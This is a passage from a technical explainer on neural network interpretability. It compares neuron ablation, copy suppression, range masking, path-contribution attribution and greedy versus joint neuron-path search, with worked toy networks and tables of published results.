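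The effect varied from prompt to prompt, and the individual results shown come from the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons. Unchanged perplexity is also only weak evidence that silencing them did no harm. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, pruning based on importance for the final answer token made reasoning accuracy collapse while perplexity barely changed.

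Comparing two relevances would still improve the repair of an image classifier. An analyst could trace all ten digits and silence only the neurons that distract from "3" and aren't necessary for any other digit. There might be few such neurons, since most neurons that lower one digit's score also raise another's.

### When removing supposedly important neurons helps

Sometimes silencing neurons that researchers expected to be essential raises accuracy. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for neurons specific to six emotions and four rhetorical devices. They chose the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on particular labels. Setting these neurons to zero should have lowered the model's accuracy on those labels, but accuracy rose for eight of the ten, including by 7.9 points for anger and 10.7 for humor,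 and fell only for surprise and sarcasm.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network is redundant and that other routes through it become dominant after the removal. That would explain why accuracy didn't fall, but it would rise only if those routes worked better than the original one. A simpler possibility is that the search selected neurons by when they are active, which doesn't show how they affect the answer. For example, a neuron that responds to jokes can still lower the score for "humor". Measuring the sign of each neuron's effect, as backward tracing does, would show which neurons support the answer and which hinder it.

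They then developed an "adaptive" mask, which weakens a different set of neurons, the 10% whose activity differs most between sentences with and without the label. If accuracy on a development set has not fallen, the procedure adjusts the selection and strengthens the mask. The adaptive mask lowered accuracy on all ten labels, by 4 to 14 points. This is weak confirmation that the original neurons were essential, because the mask targets different neurons and the procedure selects for a drop in accuracy.

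A gain in accuracy can also mean that the reduced network no longer works like the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reduced a language model to the parts needed for a particular prediction, such as "her" in "The princess lost her crown". When a search did not test the discarded parts at adversarially chosen strengths, the resulting subgraph often did much better than the full model, reaching nearly 100% accuracy. The paper treats this as a sign that such subgraphs are unfaithful, and says that much of the research on finding subgraphs probably has the same problem. By that standard, an improvement after silencing distractors isn't evidence that the remaining graph explains the network's original decision.

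Whether a part is harmful can also depend on which other parts are present. In the worked network, silencing *h*<sub>3</sub> changes the effect of removing *g*<sub>2</sub> on the first image from +2.5 to +1, and the effect of removing *g*<sub>3</sub> from −1.5 to 0. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found similar shifts when pruning whole blocks of language models according to their effect on accuracy. Blocks that initially seemed harmful became neutral or helpful after others were removed. The order of removal therefore matters, and the paper warns against using one initial ranking to decide all removals. A repair should likewise retest the remaining distractors after each step.

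### Restraint that looks like interference

GPT-2 small provides an example of useful parts that work against the right answer. In sentences like the earlier one about Mary giving John an apple, some attention heads copy "John" to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found other heads that lower the score for "John". The paper speculates that these heads help the model avoid a very high loss when it is wrong by making its predictions less confident.

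McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads on general web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score as the next prediction, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. They sampled completions from the 5% on which the head had the greatest effect, and copy suppression accounted for 80% of them. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the output remained.

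Ablating the head made the model's predictions slightly worse on average. The head looks harmful on the sentences about John and Mary because copying an earlier name happens to be correct there. Using only one type of input can therefore make a useful part look like a distractor. A trace for "3" has this risk because it uses images of only one digit.

The head also makes GPT-2 less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so. A small calculation shows why this can help. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its average loss is

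$$0.9\,(-\ln 0.99) + 0.1\,(-\ln 0.01) \approx 0.47$$

If a restraining part lowers the model's confidence to 90%, the average loss falls to about 0.33. The loss on each right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.11, but the loss on each wrong answer falls from 4.61 to 2.30. Ahmad and colleagues trace only correctly classified images, so their method would show the harm of such restraint but not the benefit.

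McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect of these heads, which might instead form to correct naive copying by earlier layers. On either account, calling the heads noise would be a mistake. McDougall and colleagues also warn that methods that look only for parts supporting the answer will give an unfaithful picture of the model. Some circuit benchmarks score the negative parts separately for this reason.

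### Silencing part of a neuron's range

If a neuron helps one class and hinders another, it may be possible to silence it only when it hinders. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's neurons often respond to several concepts, but tend to activate at different levels for each. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation for a given concept, and set the neuron to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of that mean.

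The earlier neuron with weights of −1 to "3" and +2 to "8" shows how this might help. If its activation on images of a 3 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The mask silences the neuron on the untidy 3, where its activation is 1, and leaves it active on the 8, where its activation is 2. The network now classifies both images correctly.

Haider and colleagues tested the idea by trying to make models fail on one category without hurting their performance on the others. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B when they masked 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. The first number in each cell is for silencing whole neurons, and the second is for silencing only the range.

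| Dataset | Drop in accuracy on the target category (points) | Drop on other categories (points) | Perplexity (7.0 without masking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 93 / 94 | 66 / 48 | 12.8 / 8.0 |
| Emotions | 80 / 80 | 70 / 59 | 11.6 / 8.1 |
| DBPedia-14 (types of article) | 99 / 99 | 91 / 66 | 12.2 / 7.9 |

The range mask was as effective on the target as silencing whole neurons and did less damage elsewhere, although the damage was still severe. The side effects were much smaller in GPT-2, which had been trained for these tasks. On DBPedia-14, its accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points with whole neurons silenced and by 1.5 points with the range mask.

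Some of this advantage may come from intervening less often on other inputs. The range also adds a new decision to the network, because the mask's effect on each neuron now depends on whether the neuron's activation looks typical of the target category. This makes the range mask more useful for editing a network than for explaining one.

Repairing an image classifier this way would at least not require knowing the class in advance. How well it would work depends on how much the ranges overlap. Haider and colleagues found roughly bell-shaped activations with limited overlap in the neurons most active for a concept, but considerable overlap in less active neurons and in early layers. ReLU neurons in LeNet also output exactly zero on many images, so their activations may not form a bell curve, and a range based on the mean and standard deviation may fit them poorly.

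## How can helpful and harmful paths cancel inside one neuron?

Silencing a neuron over part of its range works only if it helps and hinders at different activation levels. But a neuron can also both help and hinder the same score on the same image, because its signal reaches the output along many paths. Suppose some of these paths raise the score by 10 in total and others lower it by 10. The neuron then appears neutral in a trace, just like a neuron that does nothing.

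Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such near-cancellations in the language model Pythia-12B when it named Spain as the country Barcelona is in. In two neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the effects that passed through later layers must have been about as large as the direct ones and opposite in sign.

A fast method that estimates effects from gradients, without rerunning the network for each neuron, had missed both neurons. For example, if the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 9% brings the estimated total to about zero. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time, and average the absolute values of the results.

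### The contribution of one path

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give every path its own signed number. They start from a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The method explains the difference between the output on the actual input *x* and the output on the baseline:

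$$\Delta y = f(x) - f(x')$$

Imagine turning the baseline into the input gradually, so that a black image brightens into a picture of a 3. A number *α* runs from 0 to 1, and the input at each moment is *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′). Adding up the small changes in the output along the way gives the whole difference:

$$\Delta y = \int_0^1 \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The chain rule from calculus splits each small change among the paths. Every connection has a derivative, which is the change in the receiving neuron per unit of change in the sending neuron. In a ReLU network, this is the connection's weight if the receiving neuron is active and zero if it is not. Multiplying the derivatives along a path gives that path's share, and the sum over all paths gives the total:

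$$\frac{dy}{d\alpha} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{dA^0}{d\alpha}$$

Here *A*<sup>0</sup> is the path's input neuron, *A*<sup>1</sup> its neuron in the first layer, and so on up to the output *A*<sup>*L*</sup>. An ordinary gradient keeps only the sum, so, as *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) points out, it does not show whether a few paths dominate. Liu and colleagues keep the terms separate and integrate each one. The contribution of path *p* is

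$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{dA^0}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The integral of a sum equals the sum of the integrals, so the contributions of all paths add up to Δ*y*. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps, for example 64 images between black and the final picture.

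A positive contribution means that the path helped, the opposite of the sign convention for cuts.

The toy network from the first section shows how the sums work. Its inputs are *p* = *q* = 1, its first layer is *A* = ReLU(*p* + *q*) and *B* = ReLU(*q*), its second layer is *C* = ReLU(2*A* − *B*) and *D* = ReLU(*A* + *B*), and its score is 3*C* − 2*D* = 3. With a baseline of zero, all four neurons stay active on the way from baseline to input, so the derivatives don't change and each contribution is the input times the weights along the path.

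| Path | Input × weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *p* → *A* → *C* → score | 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 | +6 |
| *p* → *A* → *D* → score | 1 × 1 × 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| *q* → *A* → *C* → score | 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 | +6 |
| *q* → *A* → *D* → score | 1 × 1 × 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| *q* → *B* → *C* → score | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 3 | −3 |
| *q* → *B* → *D* → score | 1 × 1 × 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| Sum | | +3 |

A neuron's contribution is the sum over all paths through it, which gives +8 for *A* and −5 for *B*. Every path passes through exactly one of these two neurons, so their contributions also add up to 3. The +8 for *A* is the sum of +12 from the connection *A* → *C* and −4 from *A* → *D*. A circuit's contribution is the sum over the paths that stay inside it. However an analyst divides the paths into groups, the groups add up to the same total, which Liu and colleagues call hierarchical completeness.

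Some of these sums were already known. Adding up all paths from one pixel gives integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score pixels. Adding up all paths through one hidden neuron gives its conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes as the flow of attribution through that neuron.

### The same formula in a grammar test

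Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for a single path is mathematically equivalent to the "influence paths" that Lu, Mardziel and colleagues defined in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). In that work, the paths from an input already had to add up to that input's influence. Liu and colleagues extend this to circuits of any size, search for the strongest paths, and measure how much the paths cancel.

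Lu and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. After a phrase such as "The boys behind the tree", the model should prefer "run" to "runs". The researchers measured how much the plural in "boys" contributed to the margin of "run" over "runs" along each of 6,946 paths. A single path carried about 5% of all the positive contributions. The singular noun "tree" pushed the model toward "runs" through an equivalent path.

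To test this, they replaced the values that start the second noun's main path with their averages and left the rest of the model alone.

| Subject and second noun | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural | 74% | 94% |
| Plural, singular | 80% | 92% |
| Singular, singular | 95% | 95% |
| Plural, plural | 97% | 91% |

Removing the path helped when the nouns differed in number, as in "The boys behind the tree", and did some harm when both were plural, as in "The boys behind the trees". The path can therefore be harmful or helpful even though the model processes the second noun in the same way in both cases.

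### A neuron whose total is zero

Liu and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a small network that computes

$$d = a + b - ab$$

Neurons *a* and *b* each connect to the output *d* with weight 1. They also feed a neuron *c* = *ab*, which connects to *d* with weight −1. The baseline is zero, and the input is *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which gives *c* = 2 and *d* = 1. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, *a* = *α* and *b* = 2*α* move from the baseline to this input.

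The direct path from *a* has a derivative of 1 throughout, so it contributes +1. On the path through *c*, the derivative of *c* with respect to *a* is the current value of *b*, which grows as the input does. This path contributes

$$C_{a \to c \to d} = \int_0^1 (-1)(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = -1$$

The total for *a* is therefore zero. In a list of neuron contributions, *a* appears to have no effect, even though it raises the output by 1 along one path and lowers it by 1 along another. The direct path from *b* contributes +2 and its path through *c* contributes −1, so the four paths add up to 1, the value of *d*.

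### Searching for the strongest paths

The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so listing them all is impossible in all but the smallest networks. If each path's contribution were a single product, finding the largest contributions would be easy, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and standard algorithms can quickly find the paths with the largest sums through a layered graph.

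With integration, a path's contribution is a sum of products, one for each step. A path can be strong at one step and weak at the next, or its products can have opposite signs and cancel. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* that the usual fast methods, such as dynamic programming, no longer work.

Liu and colleagues use a best-first search instead, which first explores the partial paths that could still lead to the largest contributions. It needs an upper limit on what each partial path can become. For neuron *i* at step *t*, let *R*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) be the size of the largest product of derivatives along any route from that neuron to the output. The computer works backward from the output, where *R* = 1, using

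$$R_i(t) = \max_j \left|J_{ji}(t)\right| R_j(t)$$

where *J*<sub>*ji*</sub>(*t*) is the derivative along the connection from *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer. If a partial path ends at neuron *i* and has the product *v*<sub>*t*</sub> so far at step *t*, no way of completing it can exceed

$$|C_p| \le \sum_t |v_t|\,R_i(t)$$

Suppose there are two steps, *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 at both, and two routes lead to the output. The first route has a product of 4 at the first step and 0 at the second, and the second route has 0 and then 4. Each route contributes 4, but the upper limit is 8 because it uses the best route at each step separately.

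The search then runs as follows:

1. Put all input neurons on a list, sorted by upper limit.
2. Take the entry with the highest limit and extend it by each neuron in the next layer.
3. Put the extended paths back on the list with their own limits. A finished path goes back with the exact size of its contribution.
4. When a finished path reaches the top of the list, report it as the next strongest path.

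A finished path at the top must be stronger than every unexplored path, because the maximum possible strength of every other entry is lower. The search ranks paths by size regardless of sign, so it finds strong harmful paths as readily as strong helpful ones.

In the largest test, a network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons had about 1.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> paths. The search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop, but its memory use peaked at 80 GB, more than twice what the laptop had. It is also not guaranteed to stay fast on other networks. In GPT-2 small, storing the derivatives between just one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

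In a digit classifier with more than a billion paths, the strongest paths, fewer than 0.1% of the total, accounted for half of the output difference. Covering the same share took about 1% of the connections or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. But 0.1% of a billion paths is still a million, while 10% of a 128-neuron layer is about 13 neurons, so the list of neurons is far easier to read.

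### The silent digit neuron

The main example is a classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. Neuron 13 in the first hidden layer was chosen as an example of a "silent" neuron, one that is often active but sometimes contributes very little. It was active on 561 of the 1,012 test images of a 3, but on average contributed almost nothing to the score for "3".

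From this neuron, 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead through the next two layers to the score. Their positive and negative contributions added up to large totals that nearly cancelled, so the neuron's small net influence was not due to weak paths. Each total was similar in size to those for scores on which the neuron had a clear net influence, such as "9", which it raised, and "8", which it lowered.

The same ambiguity appeared one layer later. Some neurons in the second hidden layer passed on almost no net contribution from neuron 13. For some of these, strong paths through the third layer cancelled, while for others every path was weak. The neurons' totals alone would not have distinguished these cases.

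Liu and colleagues chose neuron 13 for its unusual behaviour, so they also measured how common cancellation was. They divided the gross contribution, which ignores signs, by the size of the net contribution. For a neuron with contributions of +10 and −8, this ratio is 18 / 2 = 9. Across 12,400 combinations of a first-layer neuron, a digit and a score, the ratio was about three times as high for paths as for the neuron's outgoing connections. Networks trained from three different random starting points gave nearly identical results.

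Part of this increase follows from arithmetic. If a connection's +2 consists of paths worth +5 and −3, splitting it raises the gross contribution from 2 to 8. Splitting can never reduce the gross contribution, so some increase was likely in any network with weights of both signs. The threefold size is the informative part, but we would need to compare it with an untrained network to know how much of it comes from training.

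### Attention heads and a model of the retina

The method also works with units larger than single neurons. Liu and colleagues applied it to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs and has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. Between any two chosen blocks, a signal can pass through a head at each block or bypass the heads through the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to. They grouped the paths by the route taken at each block and used 50 photographs of pill bottles.

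At blocks 3 and 9, most of the contribution came from paths that used a head at one block and the residual stream at the other. Paths through a head at both blocks contributed little in total, though some contributions were positive and others negative. Groups of these head pairs also changed strength together, and sometimes switched sign, across photographs of the same kind of object.

The results depended on which blocks Liu and colleagues compared. For blocks 1 and 10, paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks carried nearly the whole output. Paths through a head at block 5 were important whenever that block was one of the pair. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what the patterns of head pairs mean.

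Their third example is a convolutional network that predicts how ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, respond when a mouse watches a natural movie. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so 16 × 16 = 256 channel-level paths lead to each cell. For one cell at a moment of peak firing, they compared these paths with the cell's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark it is sensitive to. The sum of just three paths correlated with the receptive field at *r* = 0.95.

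The strongest harmful paths in this cell ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest helpful ones, and briefly became active just as the helpful paths peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that this makes the timing of the cell's response more precise. If so, the harmful paths are another case of useful restraint, and removing them would make the response stronger but less precisely timed.

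This cancellation occurred in all 36 cells. The gross contribution was typically 6.2 times the net (median), and harmful paths supplied 45% of the gross. These results describe the model better than they describe the retina, because the model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses. For the cell with the three paths, the correlation was 0.57.

### Adding up whole channels

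*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, CODEC, which calculates a contribution for every position in a channel's map and adds them up. This is the same as summing all paths through the channel, so CODEC cannot show which paths cancel, though it can show whether a channel helps at some positions in the image and hinders at others.

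Across 50,000 ImageNet photographs, channels in ResNet-50's early layers that had large positive contributions usually had large negative ones too. This link weakened in deeper layers, where a channel's contributions more often had mainly one sign. A single signed number is therefore a poorer summary of a channel in the early layers, which a backward trace reaches last.

CODEC then trains a small auxiliary network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely linked to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. Groups based on contributions worked better in such tests than groups based on activations.

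When units in the deeper half of a vision transformer were grouped by activation, removing those most active for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some units represent a class while hindering it, as some of the "emotion neurons" described earlier may also do.

Contributions are also much faster to compute than cuts, because one backward pass gives the derivatives for every neuron at once. Melander and colleagues needed 4.1 hours for all 50,000 images and 16 layers, or about 30 seconds per 100 images. Tracing one class with 100 images in ResNet50V2, a similar network, took nearly three hours. The difference in hardware can't explain a gap this large.

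### Why contributions and cuts can disagree

A contribution describes how the intact network builds its output, while a connection cut shows what happens without one part. In the last hidden layer, the two are easy to compare. If neuron *j* has the weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> to the score and the activation *a*<sub>*j*</sub>, then

$$\text{contribution} = w_j\,\big(a_j(x) - a_j(x')\big), \qquad \text{effect of cut} = -\,w_j\,a_j(x)$$

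A neuron's contribution and the effect of cutting it differ only in sign if the neuron is inactive on the baseline. For the earlier neuron whose activation always stays near 5, with a weight of 1, cutting it has an effect of about −5, but its contribution is close to zero because its activation barely changes between the baseline and the image.

This difference disappears if the intervention replaces the neuron's signal with its baseline value instead of zero. In a linear network, removing a path this way subtracts exactly that path's contribution from the output. In a nonlinear network, the result can depend on what else the analyst has removed. The table shows this for *d* = *a* + *b* − *ab* with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.

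| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of removing it after all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *d* | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| *a* → *c* → *d* | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| *b* → *c* → *d* | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| *b* → *d* | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | +1 | +1 | −3 |

Removing everything takes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, but neither column of effects adds up to −1. Cutting either path into *c* sets the product *ab* to zero, so the effects in the third column include the product twice, while those in the last column omit it. The contributions split the product equally between the two paths. Here they match the Shapley values, again with the sign reversed, but Liu and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed in other networks.

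Either measure can be zero for a neuron when the other is not. At this input, *a*'s contribution is zero, but setting *a* to zero raises the output from 1 to 2. If *b* were 1 instead of 2, setting *a* to zero would not change the output, but *a*'s contribution would be +0.5.

Contributions can also detect causes that cutting one neuron at a time misses. In the earlier example *z* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1, cutting either neuron has no effect because the other is enough to keep *z* at 1. But as *a* and *b* increase together from 0 to 1, *z* rises until each reaches 0.5, so each contributes +0.5. Like the Shapley values, these contributions don't show whether either neuron was necessary.

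A circuit's contribution can also differ from the score the circuit would produce on its own. In the toy network with the score 3*C* − 2*D*, the paths through *B* contribute −5, calculated with *C* active as it is in the full network. If we remove *A* and run the network with only *B*, the input to *C* falls to −1, ReLU turns it into zero, and the score is −2.

To see how far the measures differ in a trained network, Liu and colleagues compared the contributions of neuron 13's 100 strongest paths with the effects of path patching, which reruns the network with a different input's signal along selected paths only. They repeated the comparison under 3,001 conditions, resetting different random sets of other first-layer neurons to their baseline values. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, and the gap between the two was smaller than much of the variation between conditions.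 This result is encouraging, but it covers one neuron in a small network.

Path contributions are therefore better for finding helpful and harmful paths that cancel, while cuts are better for predicting the effect of a removal. After a trace, an analyst could compute path contributions for the neurons labelled neutral, then cut the strongest helpful and harmful connections of each one separately.

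### Which baseline?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the baseline fixes the total of the contributions, but how that total is divided among the features depends on both the baseline and the line from it to the input. That line can pass through images unlike any in the training data, where nothing has constrained the network's gradients. Liu and colleagues argue that their small steps avoid the large jumps in patching, which can push a network outside its normal range. But a half-brightened photograph may be outside that range too.

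Changing the baseline for neuron 13 from a black image to a grey one, a white one or the average of all the test digits had little effect on the total positive and negative contributions, though the small net contribution varied somewhat. The lists of the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 paths generally overlapped by more than 80% with those for the black baseline.

On most images, nearly all the strongest paths also kept their signs, but on a few images nearly all of them flipped. Suppose neuron 13's activation is 0 on the black baseline, 1 on the image and 2 on the grey baseline. Its activation rises from black to the image but falls from grey to the image, so a path that raises the score relative to one baseline, and therefore counts as helpful, lowers it relative to the other.

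In the retina model, replacing the average movie frame with a uniform grey screen left the order of the 256 paths almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96. The measured cancellation was less stable, as the median ratio of gross to net contribution rose from 6.2 to 8.2.

Photographs may be more sensitive to the choice of baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored how well integrated gradients ranked the pixels of 500 ImageNet images in ResNet18. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. These scores don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured the stability of path rankings, but they are a reason not to assume that Liu and colleagues' result holds for photographs.

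With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image never changes, so every path that starts there has a contribution of zero. This is a problem for digits because a 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the black gaps on its left side, where an 8 has ink. No path from those gaps can receive credit for the answer "3". An analyst who wants to know why the network chose "3" over "8" could use an image of an 8 as the baseline and the margin between the two scores as the output.

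## Is it better to choose neurons one layer at a time or as a whole path?

A backward trace never examines a complete route from input to output, which is what a path contribution describes. Ahmad and colleagues choose the neurons in each layer before they test the next. Computer scientists call this strategy greedy because it takes the best choice at each step and never goes back. It is fast, but choices in the top layers limit what the analyst can find below them.

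If a neuron in the last hidden layer narrowly fails the significance test, with *t* = −1.9, the trace also misses every lower neuron that acts only through it. Wrongly selecting a neuron as a target adds lower neurons that support only that target.

Testing one neuron at a time also misses neurons that matter only together, such as two that can each replace the other, and revising earlier choices wouldn't find them. Scoring several neurons as a set and searching for the best complete selection are therefore two separate ways to improve on a layer-by-layer trace. Ahmad and colleagues object that methods that account for interactions, such as Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values, need a lot of computation and often perform below the optimum.

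### Keeping only the largest contributions

An early backward method selected neurons separately for each neuron it had already kept, rather than one layer at a time or as a whole path. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) start at the class that the network predicts for an image. They multiply each activation feeding the class score by its weight and keep the fewest neurons whose products add up to at least half the score. They repeat this for every neuron they kept, down to the input, and call the result the effective path. The method needs no interventions or gradients.

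In the worked network from earlier, the score on the first image is 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.5, with one term for each of *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>. The first term alone exceeds half the score, so the effective path contains only *h*<sub>1</sub> and, below it, *g*<sub>1</sub>. The connection-cut trace also found *h*<sub>2</sub> necessary and *h*<sub>3</sub> distracting. The effective path leaves out hindering neurons because negative products can't help reach the threshold.

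That was enough for its purpose of detecting adversarial images, which are altered slightly to change the network's answer. Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of all correctly classified training images of a class and checked how much of a new image's path lay inside the merged path. In LeNet, the paths of ordinary test images lay almost entirely inside, while those of most adversarial images did not. The method treats every position in a channel's map as a separate neuron, and extracting a path took 68 seconds per image in ResNet-50.

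Searching forward also depends on early choices. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from neurons whose activation for an image ranks in the top 1%, then adds neurons in the next layer whose connection scores exceed a threshold. If a neuron scores just below the threshold, the search stops following that branch and may miss neurons further along it.

### One neuron per layer, scored together

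*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores neurons as a set. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The paper's search covers only the MLP neurons. ViT-B-16, one of the tested models, has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each.

In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues ranked neurons individually in two models with almost the same architecture but different training. The highest-ranked neurons were spread across the layers in nearly opposite ways in the two models. They argue that an explanation should include at least one neuron from each layer, because information has to pass through every layer. This argument is weaker for transformers than for LeNet, because skip connections let a signal bypass the neurons of any layer.

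To score a set, they reduce its neurons to zero and turn them all up together to their original activations. Let *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*N*</sub> be those activations and *F* the probability of the correct class. The joint attribution score is

$$\text{JAS} = \left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\right)\int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

The joint score resembles integrated gradients, which multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's own gradient and adds the products, so the total equals the change in the output. But the joint score adds up the activations and the gradients separately and then multiplies the two sums, so it also multiplies one neuron's activation by another neuron's gradient.

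Suppose the set already contains a neuron with an activation of 1 that raises the probability by 0.1 per unit. The table below compares two candidates for the next layer.

| Candidate | Activation | Gradient | Change in probability from both neurons | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful neuron | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Neuron with no effect | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |

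The neuron with no effect is chosen because its activation is large. The published results also show that the score isn't a change in probability. Its average for the largest model, ViT-L-32, was 1.0086, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

The search runs forward:

1. Score every neuron in the first layer alone and keep the highest.
2. Score every neuron in the second layer together with the one already kept, and again keep the highest.
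3. Continue to the last layer without revising earlier choices.

For ViT-B-16, this requires 36,864 scores, while scoring every possible path would require about 7 × 10<sup>41</sup>. But the search is still greedy, and it now makes its early mistakes near the input. If a first-layer neuron and a second-layer neuron can each replace the other, the first-layer neuron scores zero on its own, so the search drops it before trying the pair. The result is also only loosely a path, because the score doesn't measure whether a signal travels from one chosen neuron to the next.

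Wang and colleagues compared their method with two baselines that also choose one neuron per layer. The first chooses the most active neuron. The second uses the influence patterns of Lu, Wang and colleagues to choose the neuron with the largest product of derivatives along the path from the input. The table shows the change in accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points, after setting the chosen neurons to zero and after doubling them.

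| Model | Most active: zeroed / doubled | Influence patterns: zeroed / doubled | Joint score: zeroed / doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 / −0.33 | −0.50 / +0.46 | −2.40 / +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 / −0.45 | −1.24 / +0.83 | −3.81 / +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 / −0.86 | −1.41 / +1.12 | −5.28 / +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 / −1.00 | −15.67 / +4.15 | −26.50 / +7.28 |

These are large effects for a dozen neurons out of nearly 37,000, or 24 neurons in ViT-L-32, but they don't show that joint scoring is the reason. The joint score uses the probability of the correct class on the image being tested, and the formulas for the two baselines don't include that probability. Doubling neurons chosen to support the right answer should raise accuracy, but nobody could use this to correct a model's mistakes without already knowing the answer.

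A fairer baseline would choose the neuron in each layer with the highest individual integrated gradient for the correct class. Wang and colleagues computed such scores in their preliminary study but didn't include them in this comparison. The comparison also has no baseline of randomly chosen neurons.

The joint score had a much smaller advantage in a second experiment. For each class, the researchers kept the five neurons per layer that the search had chosen most often, set all other MLP neurons to zero, and tested new images of that class. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they chose the five neurons by activation.

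Wang and colleagues report that each experiment took 10 to 20 hours on Nvidia A40 graphics cards, or about a second for each of the 50,000 images. For each image, the algorithm as written would need 20 gradient computations for each of 36,864 candidates. The implementation probably scores many candidates at once. The paper mentions parallel computation but doesn't explain how it works.

### Core neurons and groups in NeurFlow

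*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) works backward from the score for one class. It crops images of the class into about 2,500 patches of three sizes and defines a neuron's "concept" as the 50 patches that activate it most. For each target neuron, it looks for the set of at most 16 neurons in the layer below whose removal would most change the target's concept. These "core neurons" become the next targets.

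This definition applies to the set as a whole, but a layer with 2,048 channels has about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> possible sets of 16, too many to test. Cao and colleagues' NeurFlow therefore scores each neuron individually. It uses integrated gradients to measure how much each lower neuron contributes to the target on the target's 50 patches, and keeps the 16 neurons with the largest contributions, regardless of sign.

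Ignoring the sign at this step has an advantage over the connection-cut trace, because hindering neurons also become targets. In the worked network, NeurFlow could continue through the distracting neuron *h*<sub>3</sub> and find *g*<sub>3</sub>, which helps by suppressing it. The sign survives in the strength of each connection:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{T_{ij}}{\sum_k |T_{kj}|}$$

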